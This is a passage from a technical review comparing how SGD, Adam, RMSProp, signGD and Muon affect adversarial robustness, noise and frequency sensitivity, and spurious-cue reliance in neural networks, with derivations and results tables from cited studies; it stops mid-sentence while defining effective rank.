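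Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and positive labels are more common. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third are always 1. Every example also has five private features that are zero in all other examples. A positive example has a 1 in one of its private features, and a negative example has a 1 in all five. Only the first feature helps classify new examples.

Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, and training minimizes squared error from zero weights. The initial gradients have sizes in the ratio 100 for the first feature, 20 for each of the two constant features, and 1 for each private feature in use. An adaptive method moves all these weights by the same amount, regardless of gradient size. The weights stay equal in size because all the gradients shrink in proportion as the fit improves. Training stops when every weight in use is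 1/4 or −1/4. A positive training example then scores $(1+1+1+1)/4 = 1$, and a negative one scores $(-1+1+1-5)/4 = -1$, so the fit is exact.

SGD instead converges to the solution with the smallest L2 norm. That solution puts a weight of 0.97 on the first feature, 0.013 on each constant feature, and about 0.01 in absolute value on each private feature.

A new example's private features never appeared in training, so they have no weight. The adaptive solution gives the example a score of $(y+2)/4$, which is 3/4 for a positive and 1/4 for a negative. Both scores are above zero, so it labels every new example positive. SGD's solution classifies them all correctly.

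The smallest L2 change that flips a linear classifier's decision is the size of the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative training examples, the adaptive solution has $3+n_++5n_-$ weights of size 1/4. For a new positive example, the radius is therefore:

$$\frac{3/4}{\tfrac14\sqrt{3+n_++5n_-}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{3+n_++5n_-}}$$

Khoury gives a different L2 expression because his derivation treats a negative example's five private features as one feature with weight 5. Both expressions shrink at the same rate.

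An L-infinity attack of radius $r$ can shift the score by $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The L-infinity radius is thus $3/(3+n_++5n_-)$. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, the two radii shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$. SGD's radii tend to 1 and 1/4. With 60% positive examples, the values are:

| Solution | Training examples | Accuracy on new examples | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
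|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100 | 60% | 0.185 | 0.0114 |
| Adaptive | 1,000 | 60% | 0.059 | 0.0012 |
| SGD | 100 | 100% | 0.96 to 1.01 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| SGD | 1,000 | 100% | about 1.00 | about 0.25 |

The ranges for SGD cover both classes, while the adaptive radii apply only to positive examples, the only ones the adaptive solution classifies correctly. More training data makes the adaptive solution more fragile because each training example adds private features that receive full weight. These features are zero in every unaltered new example, but an attacker can change all of them slightly.

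The solutions differ greatly in accuracy, so the table does not isolate an effect on robustness. Moving the adaptive solution's decision threshold from 0 to 1/2 makes their accuracy equal. New examples score 3/4 or 1/4, so the adaptive solution then classifies them all correctly. Every score is now only 1/4 from the threshold, so the radii drop to a third of their former values, to 0.062 and 0.0038 with 100 training examples. The robustness gap in this task therefore doesn't depend on the adaptive solution's poor accuracy.

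The task was built to separate the two kinds of optimizer, and no real dataset looks like it. Even SGD doesn't find the most robust classifier on this task. A classifier that used only the first feature would have an L-infinity radius of 1, four times SGD's, but SGD started from zero can't reach it however much data it gets.

### Which norm protects against which attack

The adaptive solution's largest weight is only 1/4, while SGD's is 0.97. Khoury remarks that one might have expected a solution with a small L-infinity norm to resist L-infinity attacks. It doesn't, because the norm that limits the attacker and the norm that matters for the weights are usually different. If an attacker's change $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|\le r$, the most it can shift a linear score is $r\|w\|_*$, where:

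$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} |w\cdot\delta|$$

The weight norm that matters for robustness is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. For L-infinity attacks, it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and for L2 attacks, it is the L2 norm. An L1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker does best by putting the entire change on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The dual is therefore the L-infinity norm, which equals that largest absolute weight, and keeping it small protects against L1 attacks.

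A dataset with one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative at (−2, −1) shows the difference. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the features and signGD moves them equally. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, uses just the first feature. The three resulting directions have these radii:

| Method | Direction of the weights | L-infinity radius | L2 radius | L1 radius |
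|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| SignGD | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each method is best against one kind of attack. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, proved that this holds for any linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels without error. Their proof covers training with the exponential loss and suitable step sizes. On such data the weights keep growing, but their direction can converge. SignGD gets the largest decrease in loss for a given limit on how far any single weight moves. In the long run, this maximizes the margin relative to the largest weight:

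$$\min_i \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\|w\|_\infty}$$

Researchers call this the L-infinity or max-norm margin. The name is easy to misread because it refers to the norm of the weights, while the margin itself is the L1 distance from the nearest training example to the decision boundary.

Faghri and colleagues checked the result on synthetic separable data with more features than examples. They searched for the largest attack each trained classifier could withstand without error. The gaps between methods grew as the number of features per example increased. These guarantees concern the training examples, so they don't ensure accuracy or robustness on new ones.

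In the private-features task, the adaptive solution has an L1 radius of $(3/4)/(1/4) = 3$ on new positive examples, regardless of the number of training examples, compared with about 1 for SGD. Moving the threshold to 1/2 to equalize accuracy reduces the adaptive radius to 1. At equal accuracy, the adaptive method is therefore much less robust than SGD to L2 and L-infinity attacks and almost no more robust to L1 attacks.

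Spreading weight evenly can also help. If a change of camera set the first feature of the (2, 1) example to zero, gradient descent's solution would keep 20% of its score and signGD's would keep about 33%.

### Does Adam share signGD's bias?

Results for signGD don't automatically apply to Adam, because Adam uses past gradients and has a constant $\epsilon$ in its denominator. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam also converges to the maximum L-infinity margin when it trains a linear classifier with the logistic loss on separable data. Gradient descent and SGD, with or without momentum, converge to the maximum L2 margin.

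The proof leaves out $\epsilon$. With a positive $\epsilon$, the gradients eventually become much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient, and the classifier drifts towards the L2 max-margin solution. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. The drift is slow because, by the time the gradients are that small, the weights have grown large in the direction that sign-like steps gave them. To turn the weight vector, the optimizer has to move it a distance comparable to its length using tiny gradients.

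With a learning rate that falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps that grows as $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$, but coming close to the L2 margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. If the learning rate falls as $1/t$, the number of steps needed to come close to the L2 margin grows exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

Fan and Szepesvári ran Adam on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features. With their smallest $\epsilon$, $10^{-11}$, about 83% of the classifier's gap to the L2 optimum remained when the updates had become almost proportional to the gradient. Adam's default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ is also small, so in a linear model of this kind the L-infinity bias should last for most or all of a normal training run.

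Adam can lose this bias when batches are small. The proofs above use the full dataset at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per step and constructs datasets on which it converges to the maximum L2 margin, just like gradient descent. On other datasets, its solution maximizes a margin whose norm depends on the data. Signum, which uses the sign of the momentum, keeps the L-infinity bias at every batch size. SignGD is therefore a better model of Adam with large batches than with very small ones.

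### Limits of the linear analysis

In a linear model, every weight multiplies an input feature, so the norm of the weights determines how sensitive the output is to the input. In a deep network, only the first layer's weights multiply input features. Later weights multiply learned features, which change during training. An optimizer that keeps the largest weight small relative to the margin therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to L1 changes in the pixels.

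Even in linear models, the attacks a network resists can depend on how its weights are arranged, not just on the optimizer. Faghri and colleagues considered a two-layer convolutional network without nonlinearities, which slides a filter over the input and then takes a weighted sum. Although this network can represent only linear functions, gradient descent no longer converges to the smallest L2 norm. It instead minimizes the sum of the sizes of the classifier's frequency components, which makes the classifier as robust as possible to changes with a limited amplitude at every frequency.

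The weight that sign-like updates put on directions the data barely uses also depends on the choice of coordinates, and a convolutional network's weights don't each correspond to a single pixel. Ma and colleagues note that signGD itself trains deep networks poorly. The margin theorems describe the limit of very long training on separable data, but developers stop much earlier and often add weight decay. Fan and Szepesvári leave both neural networks and Adam with random batches to future work.

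The linear analysis makes the testable prediction that deep networks trained with adaptive methods should be more sensitive to changes in frequencies that the training images barely contain. It gives less reason to expect SGD to be the most robust against every attack. In Khoury's tests of networks trained without adversarial examples, a different optimizer performed best in each of the four combinations of dataset and attack norm.

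## Noise, frequency and attack tests of SGD, Adam and RMSProp

Ma and colleagues tested the linear analysis's prediction on deep networks, first by comparing the networks' overall robustness and then by adding noise at chosen frequencies.

### Robustness on seven image datasets

They trained networks with SGD (without momentum), Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets of digits, clothing and photographed objects. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer ResNet for the other datasets. For each optimizer, they tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They left $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, so Adam and RMSProp stayed adaptive, and turned off weight decay for all three optimizers.

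They then measured accuracy on test images with added Gaussian noise and under the L2 and L-infinity attacks of Croce and Hein, at three strengths each. Each cell in the table below gives results for SGD / Adam / RMSProp, averaged over three networks. Robust accuracy is the mean accuracy across one noise test, one L2 attack and one L-infinity attack. The last column gives an upper limit on input sensitivity, which a later subsection examines.

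| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.72 / 99.05 / 98.90 | 77.97 / 65.64 / 63.54 | 3.80 / 5.75 / 6.21 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.20 / 90.98 / 91.15 | 77.95 / 67.60 / 71.34 | 3.83 / 8.12 / 5.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.16 / 90.73 / 90.46 | 63.21 / 57.71 / 56.47 | 26.81 / 28.70 / 37.75 |
| CIFAR-100 (top 5) | 84.67 / 85.41 / 85.18 | 55.65 / 45.25 / 47.55 | 40.41 / 41.87 / 41.71 |
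| SVHN | 96.11 / 96.48 / 96.42 | 69.08 / 65.60 / 65.37 | 22.65 / 30.45 / 28.31 |
| Caltech101 (top 5) | 85.96 / 88.08 / 88.37 | 71.42 / 55.03 / 53.16 | 18.53 / 26.20 / 45.84 |
| Imagenette | 89.44 / 89.75 / 89.77 | 67.59 / 58.86 / 57.98 | 23.99 / 28.55 / 27.11 |

"Top 5" means that a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones.

SGD had the lowest clean accuracy on six of the seven datasets, so its robustness isn't a by-product of higher clean accuracy. Its lead is also too consistent to be seed noise. If the three optimizers were equally good, the chance of SGD coming first on all seven datasets would be 1 in 2,187. SGD had the highest top-1 accuracy in 59 of the 63 combinations of dataset and perturbation. The four exceptions were all at the weakest noise level or the smallest attack radius.

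The averages combine very different tests. On CIFAR-100, the 10.4-point gap between SGD and Adam averages gaps of 18.0 points under noise, 7.1 under the L2 attack (radius 0.3) and 6.1 under the L-infinity attack (radius 4/255), so most of it comes from noise. The noise, with a variance of 0.007, typically changed a pixel by about 21 of 255 brightness levels, whereas the L-infinity attack could change it by at most 4.

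None of these networks is secure against attack. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, half the usual 8/255, accuracy was 0.93% for SGD, 0.20% for Adam and 0.33% for RMSProp. SGD's lead on CIFAR-10 is visible only at smaller radii, such as 1/255, where accuracy was 53.93% for SGD, 50.57% for Adam and 47.87% for RMSProp.

### Momentum and batch normalization

Adam uses momentum, but SGD in the main experiment did not, so Ma and colleagues repeated the SGD runs on five datasets with a momentum of 0.9. Robustness was mostly similar. But on Caltech101, accuracy under the L2 attack of radius 0.5 fell from 58.77% to 54.86%, below Adam's 57.70%. They didn't retune the learning rate, although momentum makes the steps larger, so the effect of momentum itself can't be separated from the effect of step size.

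The main experiment also left out batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the batch. Adding it changed the results on CIFAR-100 considerably:

| CIFAR-100, top prediction only | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, without batch normalization | 59.76% | 61.10% | 60.36% |
| Noise, without | 41.28% | 24.92% | 29.50% |
| L2 attack, radius 0.1, without | 28.47% | 24.30% | 28.90% |
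| Clean, with batch normalization | 72.24% | 71.36% | 70.99% |
| Noise, with | 19.23% | 18.23% | 18.03% |
| L2 attack, radius 0.1, with | 34.36% | 27.56% | 23.80% |

With batch normalization, the noise gap between SGD and Adam on CIFAR-100 shrank from 16.4 points to 1.0, while the gap under attack grew from 4.2 to 6.8. Most of the CIFAR-100 noise gap therefore depends on leaving out batch normalization, which many image networks use. On Imagenette, SGD still led Adam by 76.67% to 67.29% at the lowest noise level with batch normalization.

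### Removing frequencies from the training images

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) analysed the frequencies of different perturbations, mainly to understand data augmentation. Ma and colleagues later applied the same perspective to optimizers.

Their first test asks how much of an image a network needs for training:

1. Split each training image into wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform.
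2. Set some of the pattern strengths to zero. One version removes the weakest patterns in each image, and the other removes the highest frequencies from all images.
3. Convert the result back to pixels and train a network on it.
4. Measure accuracy on the original, unfiltered test images.

Accuracy stayed high even after Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency patterns. The network can therefore learn the task without these frequencies, which they call irrelevant.

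But a network may use a feature that can be removed without lowering its accuracy. In the earlier model with two identical features, either one is enough for perfect accuracy, yet gradient descent from zero uses both. High frequencies could be redundant in the same way. The title of a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggests that they carry useful information.

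### Adding noise to one frequency band

The second test uses networks trained on unfiltered images and changes only the test images. Ma and colleagues sorted the wave patterns by frequency and, following Wang and colleagues, divided them into ten bands with equal numbers of patterns. For a 32 by 32 image, each band holds about 102 of the 1,024 patterns per colour channel. They then drew random noise for every pattern, kept only the noise in one band, converted it to pixels and added it to the image:

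$$\Delta x^{(i)} = C^\top\big(M^{(i)} \odot \delta\big)\,C$$

Here $\delta$ is the random noise, $M^{(i)}$ is 1 inside band $i$ and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $C$ is the cosine transform matrix. Because the bands are the same size, the noise has the same expected L2 norm in each. They repeated this ten times per image and recorded the average drop in accuracy.

Noise in the lowest band hurt all networks about equally. In higher bands, the damage to networks trained with SGD quickly fell towards zero, while those trained with Adam and RMSProp remained vulnerable. This matches the prediction from the linear analysis and helps explain the gap under ordinary Gaussian noise, which has equal power at all frequencies and so lies nine tenths outside the lowest band.

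The test measures sensitivity, so it doesn't show that Adam's networks rely on high frequencies to classify images. A model can be sensitive to a pattern that plays no part in its normal predictions, as in the three-pixel example. One could test reliance by training a network on complete images, removing a frequency band from the test images, and checking whether accuracy drops.

On CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues single out frequency bands 5 to 7, on a scale from 0 to 9, as the ones where Adam and RMSProp were highly vulnerable. Natural images have the least energy at the highest frequencies, so the weakness also doesn't simply grow as the data's variance shrinks. The pattern differed between datasets. This test can't establish that taking signs caused the sensitivity, since the optimizers also differed in learning rate and in how they moved through training.

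### Does the Lipschitz bound explain the gap?

In the linear model, a longer weight vector means lower robustness. Ma and colleagues used a Lipschitz bound to look for a similar relationship in deep networks. They calculated the bound by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplying these factors together.

The product can be far higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can stretch a change by a factor of 2, so the bound is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large neural networks.

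SGD had the lowest bound and the highest robust accuracy on all seven datasets, which supports the explanation. But the differences in the bound don't match the differences in robustness well. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% above SGD's, yet the robustness gap between them was more than ten points. On CIFAR-10, RMSProp's bound was 32% above Adam's, yet its robust accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. On SVHN and Imagenette, RMSProp was slightly less robust than Adam despite having a lower bound.

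Comparing gap sizes between datasets is even less informative, because Ma and colleagues chose the noise levels and radii to make the gaps similar. The bound also grows in proportion to the logits, whose scale doesn't affect the predictions. A fairer comparison would divide each network's logit margins by its bound, since a sensitive network can still be robust if its margins are large enough. The table uses the bound alone, so some of the differences it shows may reflect logit scale.

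### A vision transformer and an audio classifier

Ma and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used a model that others had pretrained with Adam and trained only its final classification part on Imagenette. Clean accuracy was 99.18% with SGD and 99.93% with Adam. At the highest noise level, accuracy was 91.25% with SGD and 88.59% with Adam. Under the weakest L2 attack, it was 6.2% with SGD and 5.1% with Adam, and at larger attack radii every network scored zero. Because all three optimizers shared the same frozen features, these results provide little evidence about transformers trained entirely with SGD or Adam.

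On Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken words, clean accuracy was 85.14% for SGD, 85.47% for Adam and 84.67% for RMSProp. Under the weakest L2 attack, accuracy fell to 70.01%, 60.74% and 59.57%, respectively. SGD was also more robust in the image results. However, all three optimizers used a learning rate of 0.1, which is ordinary for SGD but very high for Adam, so the gap could come partly from a poor learning rate for the adaptive methods.

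### Earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Khoury tuned for robustness instead of clean accuracy. He trained 190 networks, of which 150 served to choose hyperparameters and 40 to produce the final results. Half of those 40 had ordinary training and half had adversarial training, which uses attacked images. For each attack norm, he selected the settings with the highest average accuracy over a range of radii. The final scores with ordinary training, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

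| Optimizer | MNIST, L-infinity | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | **0.49** | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | **0.06** | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSProp | **0.33** | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | **0.19** |

Adagrad is an adaptive method that scales each weight's step using all of that weight's past gradients. Khoury writes in his abstract that non-adaptive methods consistently produced more robust models, but with ordinary training they were more robust in only two of the four comparisons. The largest difference he noticed favoured an adaptive method. On MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.2, RMSProp kept 22% accuracy and Adam kept 7%.

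This conflicts with Ma and colleagues, who found SGD more robust than RMSProp to L-infinity attacks on MNIST. The different rules for selecting learning rates may be one reason. The learning rate with the best clean accuracy need not give the best robustness, so SGD could come out ahead when rates are selected for clean accuracy but behind when they are selected for robustness. The attacks also differed. Khoury used PGD with random restarts and a gradient-free attack, which may have overstated some scores. Small differences are also weak evidence because there was only one final network per cell.

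An earlier study, *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2019), found a modest advantage for SGD on MNIST. Burkard and Lagesse trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to at least 98% accuracy, then searched for the smallest L2 change that would turn one representative image of each digit into each of the other digits. The average distance was 2.28 for SGD with momentum, 2.16 for Adam and 1.98 for RMSProp. Across 100 networks trained with the SGD baseline, this average had a standard deviation of 0.03, so the differences are probably larger than seed noise.

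However, AdaDelta, another adaptive method, reached 2.27, nearly the same as SGD. Other choices mattered more than the optimizer. Moving the network's filters two pixels at a time instead of one cut the distance to 1.60, while randomly dropping half of the input pixels during training raised it to 2.63.

### Why a study of transfer attacks can find little effect

Zimmer and Karame (2025) write in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that earlier work found that optimizer choice had only a minimal effect on robustness. The paper they cite, *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024), studies a different attack and a different kind of system.

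Andreina and colleagues split CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST among three, five or seven separately trained networks, whose combined decision gives the final label. In some groups all networks use the same optimizer, and in others they use optimizers drawn from a set of nine that includes SGD, Adam and RMSProp. The comparison tests whether mixing optimizers protects the group. Mixing could show no benefit even if a network trained with SGD were more robust than one trained with Adam.

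The adversarial examples also come from a substitute network. For a small L2 attack of radius $r$, Andreina and colleagues approximate the resulting rise in the target's loss as:

$$r\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

Here $g$ is the target's gradient with respect to the input, and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. In a white-box attack the angle is zero, so only the length of $g$ matters. In a transfer attack, an optimizer that makes $g$ 20% longer but lowers $\cos\theta$ from 0.50 to 0.42 leaves the damage almost unchanged. Zimmer and Karame argue that less smooth networks resist transfer attacks better, because the substitute is typically smooth and its gradients are less aligned with those of a less smooth target.

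The studies also differ in tuning. Andreina and colleagues tuned each member's learning rate, momentum and weight decay in two rounds of up to 100 trials. Ma and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, so more thorough tuning might have narrowed some of the gaps they found.

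## When Adam and Muon learn more robust features than SGD

SGD mostly did better than Adam under noise and attacks. But Adam and Muon can do better than SGD when the test data lack a cue that the network relied on in training, because networks trained with them sometimes learn from more of the available cues.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple predictive rules before complicated ones, and sometimes never learn the complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. To measure it, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets containing cues of known complexity, defined as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use the cue. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero on some coordinate, and four if the two classes alternate in five slabs.

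One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 coordinates, one easy and 49 five-slab, each enough for perfect accuracy on its own. Shuffling the easy coordinate between examples reduced the trained networks to guessing, while shuffling the other 49 changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the easy coordinate was removed. When images showed a digit above a photo of a car or truck, four standard image networks likewise used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photos alone.

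If the easy cue is spurious, such as the background behind a bird, a network that relies only on that cue fails when the background changes. Such a network is also easier to attack because it doesn't use other predictive coordinates. Averaging $d$ equally predictive coordinates would give a classifier an L2 margin that grows as $\sqrt d$.

Tuning SGD doesn't necessarily help. When the easy coordinate predicted the label only 95% of the time and the others predicted it perfectly, networks trained with SGD reached only about 95% accuracy, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. However, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that this kind of evidence comes from partly synthetic data.

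Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several optimizers, but in their tests the easy cue always predicted the label, so a network that had learned it had little to gain from the other cues. Adam might still differ from SGD when the easy cue sometimes fails.

### Why signGD learns a bent boundary

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a case with three clusters of points in a plane. For one choice of parameters, the negative examples centre on (−0.375, 0) and the positive examples on (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster and so depends on both coordinates.

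The network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron computes $\max(0, w\cdot x)$ and has a fixed positive or negative output weight. Only examples with $w\cdot x > 0$ affect a neuron's gradient. For a neuron with a positive output weight, all three clusters push the first entry of $w$ up, but the two positive clusters push the second entry in opposite directions, so their effects on it partly cancel.

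Suppose each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.3 and $w$ points 45° above the first axis. Their gradient formula then gives an update that points 18° above the axis. Once $w$ has turned to 18°, the update points 9° above it. Under gradient descent, $w$ therefore keeps turning until it lies on the first axis, and the network ignores the second coordinate.

SignGD moves both entries by the same amount, so $w$ stays at 45°, or at −45° if it started below the axis. For neurons with a negative output weight, the steps in the second entry alternate in sign and cancel, so these neurons end up on the first axis. Adding up the neurons gives these boundaries:

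$$\text{gradient descent: } x_1 = 0, \qquad \text{signGD: } 3x_1 + |x_2| = 0$$

The best possible boundary is close to $2x_1 + |x_2| = 0$. A point at (−0.05, 0.3) is much closer to a positive cluster than to the negative one. Gradient descent's boundary puts this point in the negative class, while signGD's boundary puts it in the positive class.

SignGD ignores gradient size, which made it enlarge a useless weight in the three-pixel example but makes it keep a useful one here. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss and a limited range of cluster spacings. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and an ordinary loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 points higher than gradient descent's at a similar training loss. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was straighter than when each step used the full dataset, but still more bent than SGD's.

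### Tests with spurious cues

Vasudeva and colleagues then tested networks on images and text. In one task, digit 0 always had a red patch in the corner, and digits 1 and 2 had a green one. They trained a small network to the same training loss with each optimizer and swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam.

They also used four standard benchmarks on which a spurious cue usually, but not always, agrees with the label. Each combination of label and cue forms a group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The table gives means over four runs:

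| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Average, SGD / Adam | Worst group, SGD / Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Background | 85.74% / 86.33% | 71.95% / 73.44% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 93.73% / 94.10% | 67.64% / 68.19% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 80.17% / 81.78% | 54.38% / 67.21% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 72.99% / 83.71% | 43.72% / 69.64% |

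On the two image datasets, Adam's lead in the worst group is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs, so these results don't show a difference. Its leads of 13 and 26 points on text are far too large to be seed noise, but they may come from uneven tuning, since Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates with Adam and only one with SGD. For images, they searched over four settings with Adam and took SGD's settings from earlier work. Naganuma and colleagues tuned more widely and found SGD with momentum ahead of Adam on a version of CivilComments.

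Adam also had higher average accuracy on all four datasets, including by 10.7 points on CivilComments, so part of its worst-group lead there could come from learning the whole task better. Vasudeva and colleagues describe the average as group-balanced, so it isn't quite in-distribution accuracy, and low worst-group accuracy reduces it too. They chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labels for the spurious cue.

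The largest effects in the image experiments were on Dominoes, a version of the digit-and-photo task in which the photo always matches the label and the digit matches it in 99% or 95% of training images. Vasudeva and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images, on test images with the digit blacked out, and after retraining only the last layer on data in which the digit doesn't predict the label.

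| Network and digit reliability | Ordinary images, SGD / Adam | Digit blacked out, SGD / Adam | Last layer retrained, SGD / Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.00% / 0.20% | 0.00% / 0.41% | 60.42% / 71.37% |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.81% / 14.17% | 1.66% / 20.63% | 71.04% / 84.66% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.16% / 0.08% | 0.00% / 3.32% | 47.60% / 69.11% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.24% / 9.60% | 0.00% / 18.31% | 59.25% / 82.68% |

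When the digit was 99% reliable, networks trained with either optimizer failed almost completely on the worst group. Adam's advantage on ordinary images appeared only when the digit was less reliable, and even then, 14% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Adam had a more consistent advantage in the last column, which shows that its networks had learned more about the photos, although their final layer made little use of this information.

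Vasudeva and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, and they do not describe tuning either one. A rate of 0.001 is low for SGD on a randomly initialized ResNet, and the learning rate can change how much a network relies on spurious cues.

One experiment compared SGD and Adam, each with a tuned learning rate, on a synthetic task with 50 binary inputs. One input matched the label 90% of the time, and a complicated rule involving eight others always matched it. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 89.58% for SGD, about what the easy input alone would give, and 97.87% for Adam. With three other ways of setting the initial weights, Adam's lead was only 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points. Adam therefore seems to learn more of the complicated rule even when learning rates are tuned, but the size of the effect depends heavily on initialization.

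### Muon on corrupted images and text

Ruan and colleagues compared optimizers on ordinary corruptions, with no planted cue. They trained a ResNet-18, which is a convolutional network, for 100 passes through ImageNet and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, for 300. For every optimizer, they searched learning rates from 0.0001 to at least 1, and for the transformer they also searched weight decay. They selected settings by accuracy on clean images, so the corrupted images played no part in tuning. "Adam" here means AdamW. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over five levels of severity and three seeds:

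| Network | Optimizer | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 19.75% | 24.05% | 33.51% | 34.46% | 28.49% |
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 23.15% | **27.19%** | 37.15% | **37.75%** | 31.85% |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | **24.51%** | 27.05% | **37.65%** | 37.56% | **32.17%** |
| ViT-S | Adam | 54.52% | 42.35% | 61.19% | 58.54% | 54.12% |
| ViT-S | SGD | 47.78% | 39.09% | 55.91% | 53.75% | 49.22% |
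| ViT-S | Muon | **55.91%** | **43.97%** | **63.37%** | **60.15%** | **55.84%** |

SGD beat Adam by 3.4 points on the convolutional network and lost to it by 4.9 points on the transformer. Ruan and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes Adam's advantage on transformers to curvature that varies greatly between parts of the network, which makes a single learning rate too large for some weights and too small for others. The ranking was much the same when they froze the networks and trained a new classifier on top for four other image tasks. SGD's features beat Adam's on all four with the ResNet, and Adam's beat SGD's on three with the transformer. A ResNet result is therefore weak evidence about transformers, and the ranking under corruption may mostly reflect which optimizer trains a given architecture better.

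For text, Ruan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of two sizes with Adam and Muon and tested them on web text with typos (added, dropped, swapped or mistyped letters). They left out SGD because it doesn't train such models well. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The model with 124 million parameters had a perplexity of 39.70 with Adam and 37.89 with Muon. The model with 354 million had 33.64 with Adam and 31.92 with Muon, in one run each. Muon had the lower perplexity for every type of typo.

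Muon had the best mean for all four models. The result tables don't include clean ImageNet accuracy or clean perplexity, so it is unclear how much of this lead comes from better performance on clean data. Both perplexity reductions correspond to a drop of about 0.05 in loss per token. It is plausible that Muon also lowered the loss on clean text by 0.05, because it trains faster. If it did, typos raised the loss by the same amount in both models.

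The ResNet results hint that Muon and SGD differ in more than clean accuracy. Muon led SGD by 1.4 points on noise but trailed it slightly on blur and digital corruptions. Higher clean accuracy alone should help in every category, so Muon's features probably respond differently to noise. SGD led Adam by 3.1 to 3.6 points in every category, which is consistent with a general difference in accuracy.

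### Margins and effective rank

Ruan and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the transformers. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's final logits from that layer's output, then computed the margin between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one. Muon had the largest margin at most layers. At the last layer of ViT-S, the margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD.

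This order matches that of accuracy on corrupted data, but a larger logit scale or better accuracy on clean data could also produce larger margins. The paper's main text describes the margins as coming from corrupted data, while its appendix calls them clean margins.

Effective rank measures how many directions a layer's features use. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of features, it is:

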